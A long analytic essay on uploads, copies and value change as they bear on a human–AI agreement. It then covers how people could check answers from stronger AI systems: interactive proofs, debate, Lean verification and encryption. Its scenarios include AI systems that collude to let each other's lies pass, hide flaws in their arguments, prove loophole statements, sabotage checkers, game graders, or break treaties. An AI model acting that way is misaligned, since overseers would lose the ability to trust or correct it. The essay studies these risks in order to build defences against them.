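Parfit's argument relies on another case. People have survived the loss of half their brain, and a person would presumably also survive if surgeons moved their whole brain into a twin's body. So a person should survive if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other. Now suppose surgeons transplant both halves into different bodies, and both transplants succeed. The original person can't be identical to both of the resulting people, since they are not identical to each other, and nothing makes one a better candidate than the other. But the original's relation to each of them is the same as it would have been if the other transplant had failed. Parfit argues that a second success can't make the outcome as bad as death. He concludes that what matters is "relation R", the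 continuity of memories, intentions and character, rather than identity. Relation R can connect one person to several later ones.

Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, denies that anyone could become an upload. He thinks we are material things, specifically animals. An animal can replace all its matter gradually, but not all at once. Copying the information in a dog's brain does not move the dog, and Olson sees no reason why people should be different. Few philosophers accept his view of what we are, which Olson (2003) calls "deeply unpopular" in *An Argument for Animalism*. A common objection is that a person whose brain was transplanted into another body would seem to go with it, leaving most of the animal behind. This may show that we are not whole animals, but it gives little support to uploading, because a brain is also a material thing that nobody can turn into information.

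A better reply to Olson is that relation R could give us everything worth wanting in survival, even if the upload is strictly someone else. Olson responds by imagining kidnappers who will scan your brain without harming it, run the copy, and then torture either you or the copy, whichever you choose. If uploading preserved what matters, you ought to be indifferent, but Olson would much rather they tortured the copy, and he doubts that he is unusual. He admits that this reaction might be mistaken, and Parfit thinks many of our natural beliefs about survival are. The case is better evidence of how people would behave than of what matters in survival. People who would choose to have the copy tortured are unlikely to let it have their property.

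Gradual replacement makes survival easier to believe in. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a man called Dave who has 1% of his brain replaced each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. Losing 1% doesn't seem to turn Dave into someone else. If he is the same person after each month, he is the same person after a hundred months, when nothing biological remains of his brain. Chalmers also thinks Dave would stay conscious, because if his experience faded while he kept insisting that nothing had changed, he would be badly out of touch with it.

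The obvious reply is that small steps can add up. A heap eventually stops being a heap if we keep removing single grains, and perhaps Dave's survival is also a matter of degree. Chalmers answers that the normal turnover of matter in our brains might then be slowly killing us too. This seems a good defence of slow replacement. It is weaker when he speeds the process up until the whole brain changes at once, because the intermediate stages might be what preserves the person. Chalmers would also hesitate before instant, destructive uploading.

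Susan Schneider is more doubtful. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), she argues against the idea that a person is a pattern of information that a computer could run. She uses the example of Jake Sullivan in Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, who has an inoperable brain condition and signs his possessions and legal identity over to an android copy. After the scan, he is still in the scanner and still ill. The android has his pattern too, but only one of them can be Jake, so having the pattern can't be enough. Schneider considers also requiring that a person follow an unbroken path through space and time, and says this would rule out uploading of any kind. It would rule out Jake's kind, but gradual replacement seems to meet the requirement, because Dave's brain never leaves his skull while the circuits take over.

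Philosophers are unlikely to settle this soon. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, which Chalmers cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation, and 31% thought it was death. Parfit compares such questions to asking what happened to the French Socialist Party when it split in 1881. Somebody who knows all the details of the split learns nothing more by deciding which new party, if either, was the old one. Even so, somebody had to decide who got the party's money, and an agreement between humans and AI could likewise stipulate that an upload inherits the original's property and vote.

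Stipulating that uploads are the same people as the originals would not make anyone survive uploading. If Olson is right, a law that treated them as the same people could encourage millions to die in the belief that they would survive. People should therefore not have to upload to keep rights they already have.

### A thousand copies

On Parfit's view, each of a thousand faithful copies has what matters in survival. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that his definitions also make relation R hold between the branches, so each copy would survive in the other 999. This is hard to accept once the copies have spent years apart and no longer share recent memories or plans. Walker (2011) separates the type from the token, roughly as we separate a novel from a printed copy of it. He thinks an upload is a new token of the same type, which would make a thousand copies a thousand tokens of one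 type. He also thinks preserving the type could be worth losing the original token.

Neither account determines what the copies should own. When the original body survives, Chalmers finds it natural that the biological Dave keeps his possessions and friends, while the digital Dave has some rights but no claim to these. In *Mindscan* the contract has the opposite effect, and the biological Jake is sent to a colony on the Moon. If nobody agrees on the rule before the scan, the original and the copy will each wake up convinced that they own everything.

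The copies would pass the values test at first, because they would all start with the original's values. But they would add very little to the representation of unmodified people. A thousand copies of one retired engineer would know what only one life was like, so surveying them would be no more informative than talking to the engineer.

### A rewritten mind

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argues that people could become radically more capable and still be themselves. He contrasts this with turning an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, into the composer Joseph Haydn. Bloggs would lose all his memories, goals and character, so the result might be good for Haydn but of no use to Bloggs. Bostrom thinks the case for survival is strongest when all of these conditions hold:

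- The changes add or improve abilities without removing old ones.
- They happen gradually.
- The person freely and competently chooses each step.
- The person can still use the old abilities from time to time.
- Old memories remain, along with many basic desires.
- Many relationships remain.
- The change fits the person's own life story.

A rewritten upload might meet some of these conditions and still end up with alien values. Suppose each monthly upgrade replaces 1% of the remaining original values. About 37% would be left after 100 months, and less than 1% after 500. Chalmers thinks a person could survive becoming a wholly different kind of mind if each stage was reasonably continuous with the one before. So an upload could pass his version of the continuity test at every step and still fail the values test at the end.

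Bostrom's best argument is that children also change enormously as they grow up. An adult may remember nothing of infancy and want none of the same things, yet we don't think growing up is bad for the child. A standard of identity strict enough to rule out enhancement would also rule out growing up.

This is persuasive about survival, but it also counts against treating the enhanced person as an ordinary human in every respect. An adult is the same person as the child they once were, but they can't claim a place at primary school, and having been a child doesn't entitle them to speak for today's children, least of all about how much adults should pay for their care. A rewritten upload could likewise be the same person as a former human without belonging to the group that a treaty protects.

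*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* raises a different objection to Bostrom. It argues that wanting to become posthuman makes sense only if identity is something beyond our physical and psychological features, but the usual argument that we can become posthuman assumes that identity consists only of those features. The objection is serious for someone whose reasons for uploading would be selfish. It matters less for an agreement, because people can care about successors they don't expect to be, as parents care about their children.

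Nicholas Agar opposes radical enhancement because it could harm people who aren't enhanced. In the summary of his argument in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), posthumans might have higher moral status, more power and a greater capacity for well-being than we do. Their claims to scarce resources could then outweigh ours, which gives us a reason not to create them. The strongest reply is that human needs are tiny compared with the resources available. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 0.01% of all resources to humans and the rest to minds that benefit more from them. Even 0.01% of the Sun's output is over 100,000 times the energy that reaches the Earth. Everyone could do well under such a division, but Agar's worry remains because the more powerful posthumans would have to keep honouring it.

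### Where the tests disagree

| Case | Continuity | Human values | Representation of unmodified people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified person | Passes | Usually passes | Usually passes |
| Faithful upload | Has what matters for Parfit; fails for Olson; most plausible for Chalmers if gradual | Passes at first | Doubtful, since it remembers their needs but no longer shares them |
| Upload running as a thousand copies | As for one upload, except that they can't all be the original | Passes at first, then the copies diverge | Adds little to one upload |
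| Upload almost wholly rewritten | Passes for Chalmers if each step was small | Probably fails | Fails unless unmodified people appoint it |

An AI system with no human past could do better than the rewritten upload on the tests of values and representation, since designers might give it humane values and unmodified people might hire it as their lawyer. It would fail only the continuity test. If values or representation were enough for membership, any number of AI systems could count as human stakeholders.

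The three tests are more useful when each serves a different purpose. Continuity is the best basis for property and debts, because those already follow a person through life, however much the person changes. Representation should decide who can give up the protections of unmodified people. The values test is the most tempting of the three, but also the most dangerous as a condition of membership, because somebody would have to judge whose values were human enough, and a hostile judge could exclude many ordinary people.

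### Votes for copies

If each copy could vote, an upload running as a thousand copies would have a majority in a town with 999 other voters. Shulman and Bostrom call such copies "voting-clones" and suggest that their creator might have to share one vote with them. Each of the thousand would then have a thousandth of a vote, so nobody could gain voting power by running more copies.

Limiting copying looks like discrimination against copies. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. To decide whether a restriction is fair, they suggest imagining the same situation among biological people. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit the number of babies or require a deposit for their upkeep. If those limits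 would be fair, similar limits on copying could be fair too.

Having a person's copies share one vote makes sense on the day of copying, when they agree about everything. Fifty years later, they may belong to different parties and have little in common besides their childhood, and it would be hard to justify giving each of a thousand copies a thousandth of a vote. Requiring a permit before copying seems fairer in the long run, because only permitted copies would exist and each could have a full vote.

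However, permits only slow the change in the electorate. If a population of one million uploads doubled every year, it would outnumber ten billion unmodified people within 14 years. If permits limited its growth to 1% a year, this would take over 900 years, assuming the unmodified population stayed the same. Unmodified people who wanted permanent protection would need rights that a majority of the whole electorate could not remove.

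### Whose side enhanced people would be on

Uploads would share many practical interests with AI systems. Both would want cheap electricity, plenty of chips and strong legal protection for running software, and neither would need farmland, drinking water or breathable air. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would experience a one-week public consultation as 19 years of waiting, and would probably prefer courts and parliaments that moved too fast for unmodified people to follow.

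Welfare payments could cause a worse conflict. Shulman and Bostrom suppose, for illustration, that the energy needed to support one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. A human would then cost 120 times as much to keep alive. A basic income of ten times what a digital mind needs would be comfortable for an upload, but it would pay only a twelfth of a human's bare living costs. Uploads and AI systems could vote for it in the name of equality. (An early upload might use more power than a person, and would then be on the humans' side of this argument.)

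For a time, friendship and family would still tie many uploads to unmodified humans. Many would have unmodified parents or children, and would remember being hungry or ill. But in Bostrom's description of becoming posthuman, which he means to be attractive, the person drifts away from old friends in the pub while still within the normal human range. By the 170th birthday, the person's friends speak a language that expresses thoughts unmodified humans can't have. Shulman and Bostrom add that people may by then have closer ties to the AI systems they work with than to human strangers. Personal ties could therefore make an upload loyal to either unmodified humans or AI systems.

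Some people would also refuse enhancement on principle. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a range of opinion from transhumanists, who want enhancement to be widely available, to bioconservatives. If enhanced people ran the political system, they might think the refusers had chosen their own poverty.

Expelling enhanced people from the human side would still be a mistake. They might be the only people able to follow what AI systems were doing, and a human side with loyal members at parity would be much harder to attack. Expulsion would also give them a strong reason to ally with AI systems. Unmodified people would do better to keep them as members and colleagues without giving them sole power to negotiate.

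### Whether the agreement binds successors

A treaty can outlive everyone who signed it, because states continue while their populations change. Dividing a state raises harder questions. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia kept its seat on the United Nations Security Council. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, both new states had to apply for UN membership, and they divided most of the federal property two to one, roughly in line with population. Negotiators settled these questions without first establishing which state was "really" the old one.

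When people copy themselves, each copy should be bound in full by the original's duties of restraint, but the copies should divide the original's property among them. Parfit suggests that each person who results from a division may deserve punishment or reward for what the original did. If promises carry over in the same way, all thousand copies of someone who promised not to build a weapon must keep the promise. Otherwise anyone could escape a promise by making a copy. But someone with a right to a thousandth of a lake should not gain a right to the whole lake by making a thousand copies. Debts fall between these cases, because a lender owed $1,000 should be able to pursue any of the copies but collect only once.

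Value change creates a risk that ordinary treaties don't face. An AI company that sold mental upgrades could use each one to make its customers slightly more willing to give up human land. Eventually humanity's successors might freely vote to surrender everything, and genuinely want to. Shulman and Bostrom consider the reverse, in which people design digital minds that reliably support human rights and privileges. They ask whether it is objectionable to engineer someone's consent, and point out that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences. This defence doesn't cover a seller who alters an existing person, because that person already has preferences and may not know how the upgrade will change them.

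### Drafting the clause

A definition based on species would be simple, but it would exclude every upload. It might also exclude people with heavily edited genes, since some supporters of transhumanism think enhancement could produce a new species, as Oderberg (2014), in *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?*, notes. A definition that included anyone descended from humans in any sense could end up including AI systems trained on human writing. A workable clause might read:

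> The human party consists of every living human and every mind that continues a human's life through recognised procedures which that person freely chose. Minds that continue the same person share one vote and one person's property, unless a permit issued before copying provides otherwise. Each of them owes that person's duties. People who depend on a biological body must separately consent, by majority, to any reduction in their land, food, income or legal protection.

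Under this clause, a faithful upload is a member, even if Olson is right that it is not the same person. A thousand copies without permits share one vote. A rewritten upload keeps its property and its promises, but cannot take part in the separate vote about people who still need food. An AI system with humane values is not a member, though the human party could employ it.

The "freely chose" condition needs the most protection. The parties could ban AI systems on the other side of the agreement from supplying upgrades, and require a long delay between upgrades. An upload could also keep a backup from before each major change, and an independent court could run the backup and ask whether it approved of the result. That would be a good test of whether the upload's values had changed, but the court would then have to decide what to do with the backup, who might be a person and might not want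 to be switched off.

The clause refers to people who "depend on a biological body" because "unmodified" is too hard to define. Vaccines, pacemakers and embryo selection all modify people in some sense, but none of them ends a person's dependence on a biological body. The clause's wording still assumes that a court can count separate individuals, which may be impossible if minds merge or share memories. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* makes a similar objection to a later set of proposals by Bostrom and Shulman. It compares them to an adaptation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and predicts that the categories behind the Declaration will not survive an intelligence explosion.

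A separate vote for biological people could become absurd if nearly everyone uploaded. If only 100 biological people remained, 51 of them could block any change to resources that the agreement had reserved for billions. The parties could avoid this by guaranteeing a fixed amount of land and energy per biological person instead of a fixed total. The reserve would then shrink as people chose to upload, and the last hundred would still have enough to live on.

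## Checking answers as leverage for the weaker party

Biological people with a separate vote would still have to judge proposals from minds far more capable than their own. They would not always need to match those minds, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The verification gap is this difference in work. Where it is large, people could use answers from an AI system they didn't trust and sometimes tell whether it was keeping its promises.

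### Factoring and multiplying

You can find the factors of 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, until the 23rd attempt, 83, succeeds, but if you are given the answer, 83 × 97, you can check it with a single multiplication.

The difference in work between factoring a number and checking the factors grows quickly as the numbers get longer. RSA-896, a 270-digit number from a public factoring challenge, is the product of two 135-digit primes. Trying each prime in turn would take more than 10^130 divisions. Much better methods exist, but nobody published the factors until 2026. Multiplying the factors together takes 135 × 135, or 18,225, single-digit multiplications and some addition. A patient person could do it with pencil and paper in about a week.

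Multiplying the factors gives the same result whoever supplied them. A superintelligence may find factors that no person could, but it can't make a careful person who multiplies 83 by 98 get 8,051 instead of 8,134.

### P, NP and certificates

A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. It belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check within the same kind of limit. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most experts believe that some NP problems are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

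The standard example of an NP problem is 3-SAT. For instance, a host may have to choose guests under many conditions such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carla", each with at most three parts. The question is whether any guest list satisfies them all. A list that works is its own certificate, because the host can check the conditions one by one. Finding such a list is harder. With 100 possible guests there are about 1.3 × 10^30 lists, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need 40 trillion years. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 whose running time for n guests grows as 1.618^n instead of 2^n, which would reduce the 40 trillion years to about 25,000.

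3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP and prove that P = NP. Whether P equals NP is still an open question, as Cook noted in late October 2026.

Certificates for NP problems prove only "yes" answers. If no guest list satisfies the conditions, nobody knows of a kind of short evidence that would always prove it. The same goes for the claim that White can force a win from some position in a chess-like game on a huge board, because the evidence would have to cover every possible reply by Black. For claims like these, it helps if the checker can ask questions.

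### Asking random questions

Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. A friend who was lying would have to guess, and would get 20 answers in a row right only about once in a million attempts, so 20 right answers would convince the colour-blind person of a difference they can't see.

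A similar method can check how many solutions a formula has. One example is the formula "a or b", with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. The expression a + b − ab equals 1 for the three combinations that satisfy the formula and 0 for the fourth, so its four values add up to 3. In the table, an honest prover claims three solutions and a liar claims four.

| Step | Honest prover | Liar |
|---|---|---|
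| Prover adds up the two cases of b and sends a formula in a | a + 1 | 2a + 1 |
| Checker adds its values at a = 0 and a = 1 | 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed | 1 + 3 = 4, as claimed |
| Checker picks a = 5 at random and works out the formula | 6 | 11 |
| Prover sends a formula in b for a = 5 | 5 − 4b | 5 + b |
| Checker adds its values at b = 0 and b = 1 | 5 + 1 = 6, as expected | 5 + 6 = 11, as expected |
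| Checker picks b = 7 at random and works out the formula | −23 | 12 |
| Checker works out a + b − ab directly | −23, so the claim stands | −23, so the claim fails |

A liar has to send a false formula in the first round, since the true one doesn't give the total the liar claimed. Both formulas are straight lines, so they agree for at most one value of a. If the checker picks a at random from a trillion numbers, the liar has at most one chance in a trillion of escaping in that round, and otherwise has to lie again in the next. With two variables it would be quicker to count the solutions directly, but with 100 variables the checker does 100 rounds of fairly simple algebra instead of going through about 10^30 cases.

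Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this technique, and Adi Shamir used it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a powerful, untrusted prover can convince a weak checker through questions and answers. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who wins a game of Go under perfect play, if the number of turns is limited. So a superintelligence could in principle prove to a beginner that Black wins from a certain position, without the beginner having to understand the strategy.

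Shamir's guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, as long as the prover can't predict the checker's random choices. But the prover may need an astronomical amount of computing to answer honestly. On a large enough board, a mature civilisation could not produce the proof, although people could have checked it.

### Debate between two AI systems

The method in the table also requires an exact formula, but people often want to check claims that rest partly on human judgement. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, with each rewarded only if it wins.

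In one example, Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some large number, and Bob thinks she is lying. Alice has to say how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. Bob picks a half whose count he says is wrong, Alice splits it again, and they go on until a single number is left, which takes 20 rounds for a range of a million numbers. The judge then only has to test whether that number is prime.

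Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters and a judge who can do only polynomial-time checks, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. In their much more modest early experiment, two programs argued about which digit an image showed, and each could reveal a few pixels to a weak classifier that acted as the judge. With six pixels, the debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59% to 89%.

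A judge can settle a debate about a long computation by reading very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of debate in which Alice writes down every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. For a computation of about a trillion steps, the judge reads 40 bits to find out which step Bob means and three more to check it. If the computation becomes a thousand times longer, the judge reads only ten more bits. People could therefore keep up with a growing volume of AI work, at least on questions that break down into simple steps.

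Debate requires Bob to be about as capable as Alice and to want to expose her. Irving and colleagues' central assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they acknowledge that this might not be true in a given setting. Two AI systems that both wanted people to believe something false could let each other's lies pass. So humans would need at least one capable AI system on their side, or one whose interests conflicted with the other's.

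### Arguments that hide their flaws

A debater can sometimes get away with a lie because nobody can identify which of her statements is false. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of her ten statements is false. But he would have to factor the number to find out which one, so he can only guess, and Alice will probably win.

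*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob estimates the probability that each of Alice's statements is true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a statement to examine further and says whether his estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. If neither of them knows which of the ten ranges contains the factor, Bob can give each statement a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his error falls to about one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't find herself.

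Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can keep up with Alice in this way using not much more computing than she does. But the computing he needs rises steeply with the number of statements in each round. In their bound, going from two statements to ten multiplies it by about 80 million, so Alice generally has to divide her argument into only a few parts at a time.

The protocol also limits honest provers, because it accepts only stable arguments, in which small doubts about the parts produce only small doubts about the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, serious errors in a few of them won't change the majority. But a proof with 1,000 essential steps, each independently 99.9% likely to be right, has a 63% chance of containing a mistake. Bob can defeat an argument like this even when it is correct. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than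 accepting a wrong one, but people would have to turn down some true and valuable advice.

The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks with each round. For an argument ten levels deep and as stable as the drug example, the guaranteed reward is about one four-millionth of the largest reward available in the last round. Such a weak signal would be hard to detect in training.

The second debater may not be needed. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes protocols in which a single AI system proves a claim that depends on many human judgements, and people make only a small sample of those judgements themselves. This works if a few wrong judgements would not change the answer. It can't work in general, because some answers depend on every judgement being right, and people would then have to check them all.

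Sampling can't protect a treaty, for example. If one sentence out of 10,000 gives away the humans' land, somebody who reads 100 sentences at random has a 1% chance of finding it. People would have to read the whole treaty or keep it short.

Some of Chen and colleagues' protocols are secure only against provers with limited computing power, because they rely on cryptography. Humans facing a mature AI civilisation would be better off with the protocols that work against any prover, although these require more effort from the checker.

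### Proofs that a computer has checked

People have gone further in mathematics than in any other field in accepting answers without trusting whoever found them. Lean is a computer language in which every step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program at its core checks each step. The program applies the same checks whether the proof came from a famous mathematician or a deceptive AI system.

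In 2026 AI systems began to prove major theorems in this form. That November, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentioned a newly claimed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

Anthropic and OpenAI also refuted a well-known conjecture about 3-SAT in October, each with a Lean proof. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the main algorithm with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output. The page that hosts the paper lists human understanding of the result as "some parts". The Lean proofs therefore let anyone be sure that the theorem was true before anyone fully understood why.

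People understood the proof fairly quickly. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had both posted simpler versions. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own but that ChatGPT had been "invaluable" in working them out. It is encouraging that people could follow an AI discovery, but this proof may have been unusually easy to simplify. A mature AI system might produce theorems whose shortest proofs take a million pages.

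### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The conjecture disproved in October was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. They proposed that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed constant above zero. A better algorithm might lower the constant in the exponent, but never below c. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so it can be false even if P ≠ NP is true.

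OpenAI's algorithm takes a number of steps that grows roughly as

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) eventually approaches zero, which refutes the hypothesis, but it does so very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.13 when there are 2^10,000 variables and 0.02 when there are 2^1,000,000.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider worked out how large a problem must be before the algorithm does better than trying every possibility. The version that achieves OpenAI's best bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has over 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80, so even a civilisation that turned every star into computer memory could not store a problem large enough for the algorithm to help.

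The refutation therefore does not change the practical verification gap for 3-SAT. It matters more for theory, because researchers had used the hypothesis to derive limits on many other problems, such as finding large groups of mutual acquaintances in a network. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that those limits might still be correct, but the arguments for them no longer work. He adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP problems, including the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities).

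Still, many experts had built on the hypothesis for 27 years before two AI systems independently refuted it within weeks of each other. Future algorithms might be fast enough to use. People who planned for technological maturity by assuming that some problem will always be hard would be relying on an unproven conjecture that could also be false.

### What a more intelligent prover can't change

If finding answers to a problem is much harder than checking them, even with the best possible method, then that gap is a mathematical fact and no increase in the prover's intelligence will remove it. Most other human advantages last only until AI systems improve.

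A reliable check doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. If somebody discovered a fast, practical method for every NP problem, a false factorisation would still fail when people multiplied it out, and Lean would still reject a bad proof. The verification gap for those problems would mostly disappear because people with ordinary computers could find the answers themselves. They would need AI systems less, but they would lose nearly all the cryptography that protects their secrets.

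People also need a machine they can trust to do the checking. If AI systems designed all the chips and wrote all the software, a sabotaged computer could accept an invalid proof. People could guard against this by checking the same proof on several simple computers of different designs, including old ones built before AI was capable of sabotage. A checking program can be small enough for one person to read, unlike the systems that find the proofs.

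### What people could gain from checking

The clearest benefit is access to discoveries. People could ask an untrusted AI system for theorems, efficient timetables or chip designs with a proof that they calculate correctly, and keep whatever passed the check. At technological maturity, the answers they kept would not go out of date. Checking would help less in medicine, where people would still need a trial to find out whether a drug was safe.

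Checking also makes some treaty terms easier to enforce. Both sides could rely on a rule that allocated a fixed amount of sunlight to humans, because people could measure the light with their own instruments. A promise to "respect human culture" would cause endless arguments. Many terms fall somewhere in between:

| Claim by an AI system | How people could check it | What they would still have to trust |
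|---|---|---|
| These two numbers are the factors of this one | Multiply them | Their own arithmetic |
| This theorem is true | Run the proof through Lean | That the formal statement means what they think |
| This program never copies itself | Check a proof about its code | That the computers are running this program and no other |
| We have paid the right amount of tax | Repeat the calculation | That the declared wealth is complete |
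| This constitution would be good for people | No certificate exists | Nearly everything |

In the third and fourth rows, mathematics can show that a conclusion follows from some information, but not that the information is true. To check the information, people would also need inspectors, sensors and access to sites. Treaty drafters could make this checking easier by choosing terms that depend on a few large, visible things, such as the number of solar collectors, rather than on what happens inside a computer.

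### Keeping secrets

Most encryption relies on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. In the RSA system, anyone can use a published number to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows its two prime factors can decrypt it. If this kind of protection held at technological maturity, humans could make plans, run elections and hide retaliatory weapons without AI systems reading their messages.

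Until 2026, the largest RSA challenge number that anyone had publicly factored was 829 bits long. The factoring of the 896-bit RSA-896 that year is a warning, because many older systems used 1,024-bit keys, which are not much longer.

Longer keys are still much safer. Compared with an 896-bit number, a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times harder to factor and a 2,048-bit number is tens of billions of times harder, by the usual estimate for the best known method. But a large quantum computer could factor all of them quickly, and a mature civilisation would presumably have one.

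Governments and companies are therefore moving to encryption based on other problems, which they hope quantum computers can't solve. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks AI has become good at breaking codes at an ideal moment, unless it solves all of the hard problems, because it can expose weak candidates while the new standards are still under discussion. Green also mentions "Minicrypt", Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which people can encrypt messages with a key they already share but not with a published key, as RSA does.

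A proof that P ≠ NP would not settle the matter either. It would show that certain problems have some hard cases, but encryption needs a way to generate cases that are nearly always hard, and there might be no such way even if P ≠ NP.

The one-time pad is an old encryption method that no amount of intelligence can break. Two people share a secret list of random digits as long as the message, add one digit to each character, and never use the list again. Without the list, an eavesdropper cannot work out the message, because every message of that length is equally consistent with the encrypted text. Somebody has to deliver the lists by hand, which is inconvenient, but a single memory card could hold enough random digits for a lifetime of written messages. An AI system could still read a message by watching the sender type it.

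### Stating the right theorem

A proof checker can't test whether people asked the right question. Suppose an engineer wants a proof that a bridge is safe and receives a correct proof that it can carry 40 tonnes in still air. The bridge might still fall down in a storm.

Szeider compared the statement that Lean had verified for OpenAI's result with the theorem in the paper. He found that the verified statement correctly expressed the intended result, but with a slightly weaker bound. This difference was harmless, but a hostile AI system could prove a statement that looked like the one people wanted and left a loophole.

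Experts make such mistakes even when nobody is trying to mislead them. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper on prover-estimator debate was wrong because the definition of stability was faulty. Three researchers found the error, corrected it and became co-authors. Ordinary people would find it even harder to turn "don't harm us" into a formal definition that a superintelligence could not exploit.

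An AI system could also mislead people by choosing which truths to prove. For example, it could correctly prove that a trade has many benefits but leave out a drawback, and checking the proofs would not reveal the omission.

### Judgements that have no certificate

Many of the decisions that matter most to people have no certificate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. There were no correct answers to compare with, so the study used the opinions of experienced researchers, who discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the labels about which the researchers felt strongly, but still estimated that people would agree with those labels just 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time.

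The test had only 92 pairs, so a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. The August result is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing. One reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. That may be right, and a model that disagrees with the researchers might even have better judgement than they do, but nobody has a way to show it.

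AI does much better where researchers can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, that public tests already measure. The best methods reduced the failures significantly. When the only measure is a judge's opinion, a system may learn to please the judge. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wants, and that it seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly.

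At technological maturity, AI systems would probably have much better judgement than they do now, but people might still be unable to confirm it. People could trust an AI system's mathematics completely without knowing whether to take its advice on how to raise children or when to give up territory. On such questions, they would have to rely on its track record, look for disagreements between rival systems, or make the decision themselves.

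### Checking without enforcement

Being able to check an answer doesn't oblige anyone to provide one. An AI system that needed nothing from people could refuse to prove its claims, or prove that it had broken a treaty and keep breaking it. Similarly, a homeowner who can prove that the neighbours moved the fence may not get it moved back unless a court orders it or the neighbours would lose something by refusing.

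## Agreements when the gap has stopped changing

A stronger party has more reason to keep an agreement if it would lose something by breaking it. If the capability gap and the division of resources have both stopped changing, that loss should stay about the same, and an agreement might last a very long time, whether or not it is good for humans.

### Creatures too weak to resist

In *Of Justice*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures who live among people but are too weak, in body and mind, ever to make people feel the effects of their resentment. He thought people should treat them gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice. The creatures would own things only as long as people let them. In Hume's view, rules of property exist because they are useful, and people who lose nothing by taking what they want have no use for a rule against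 it.

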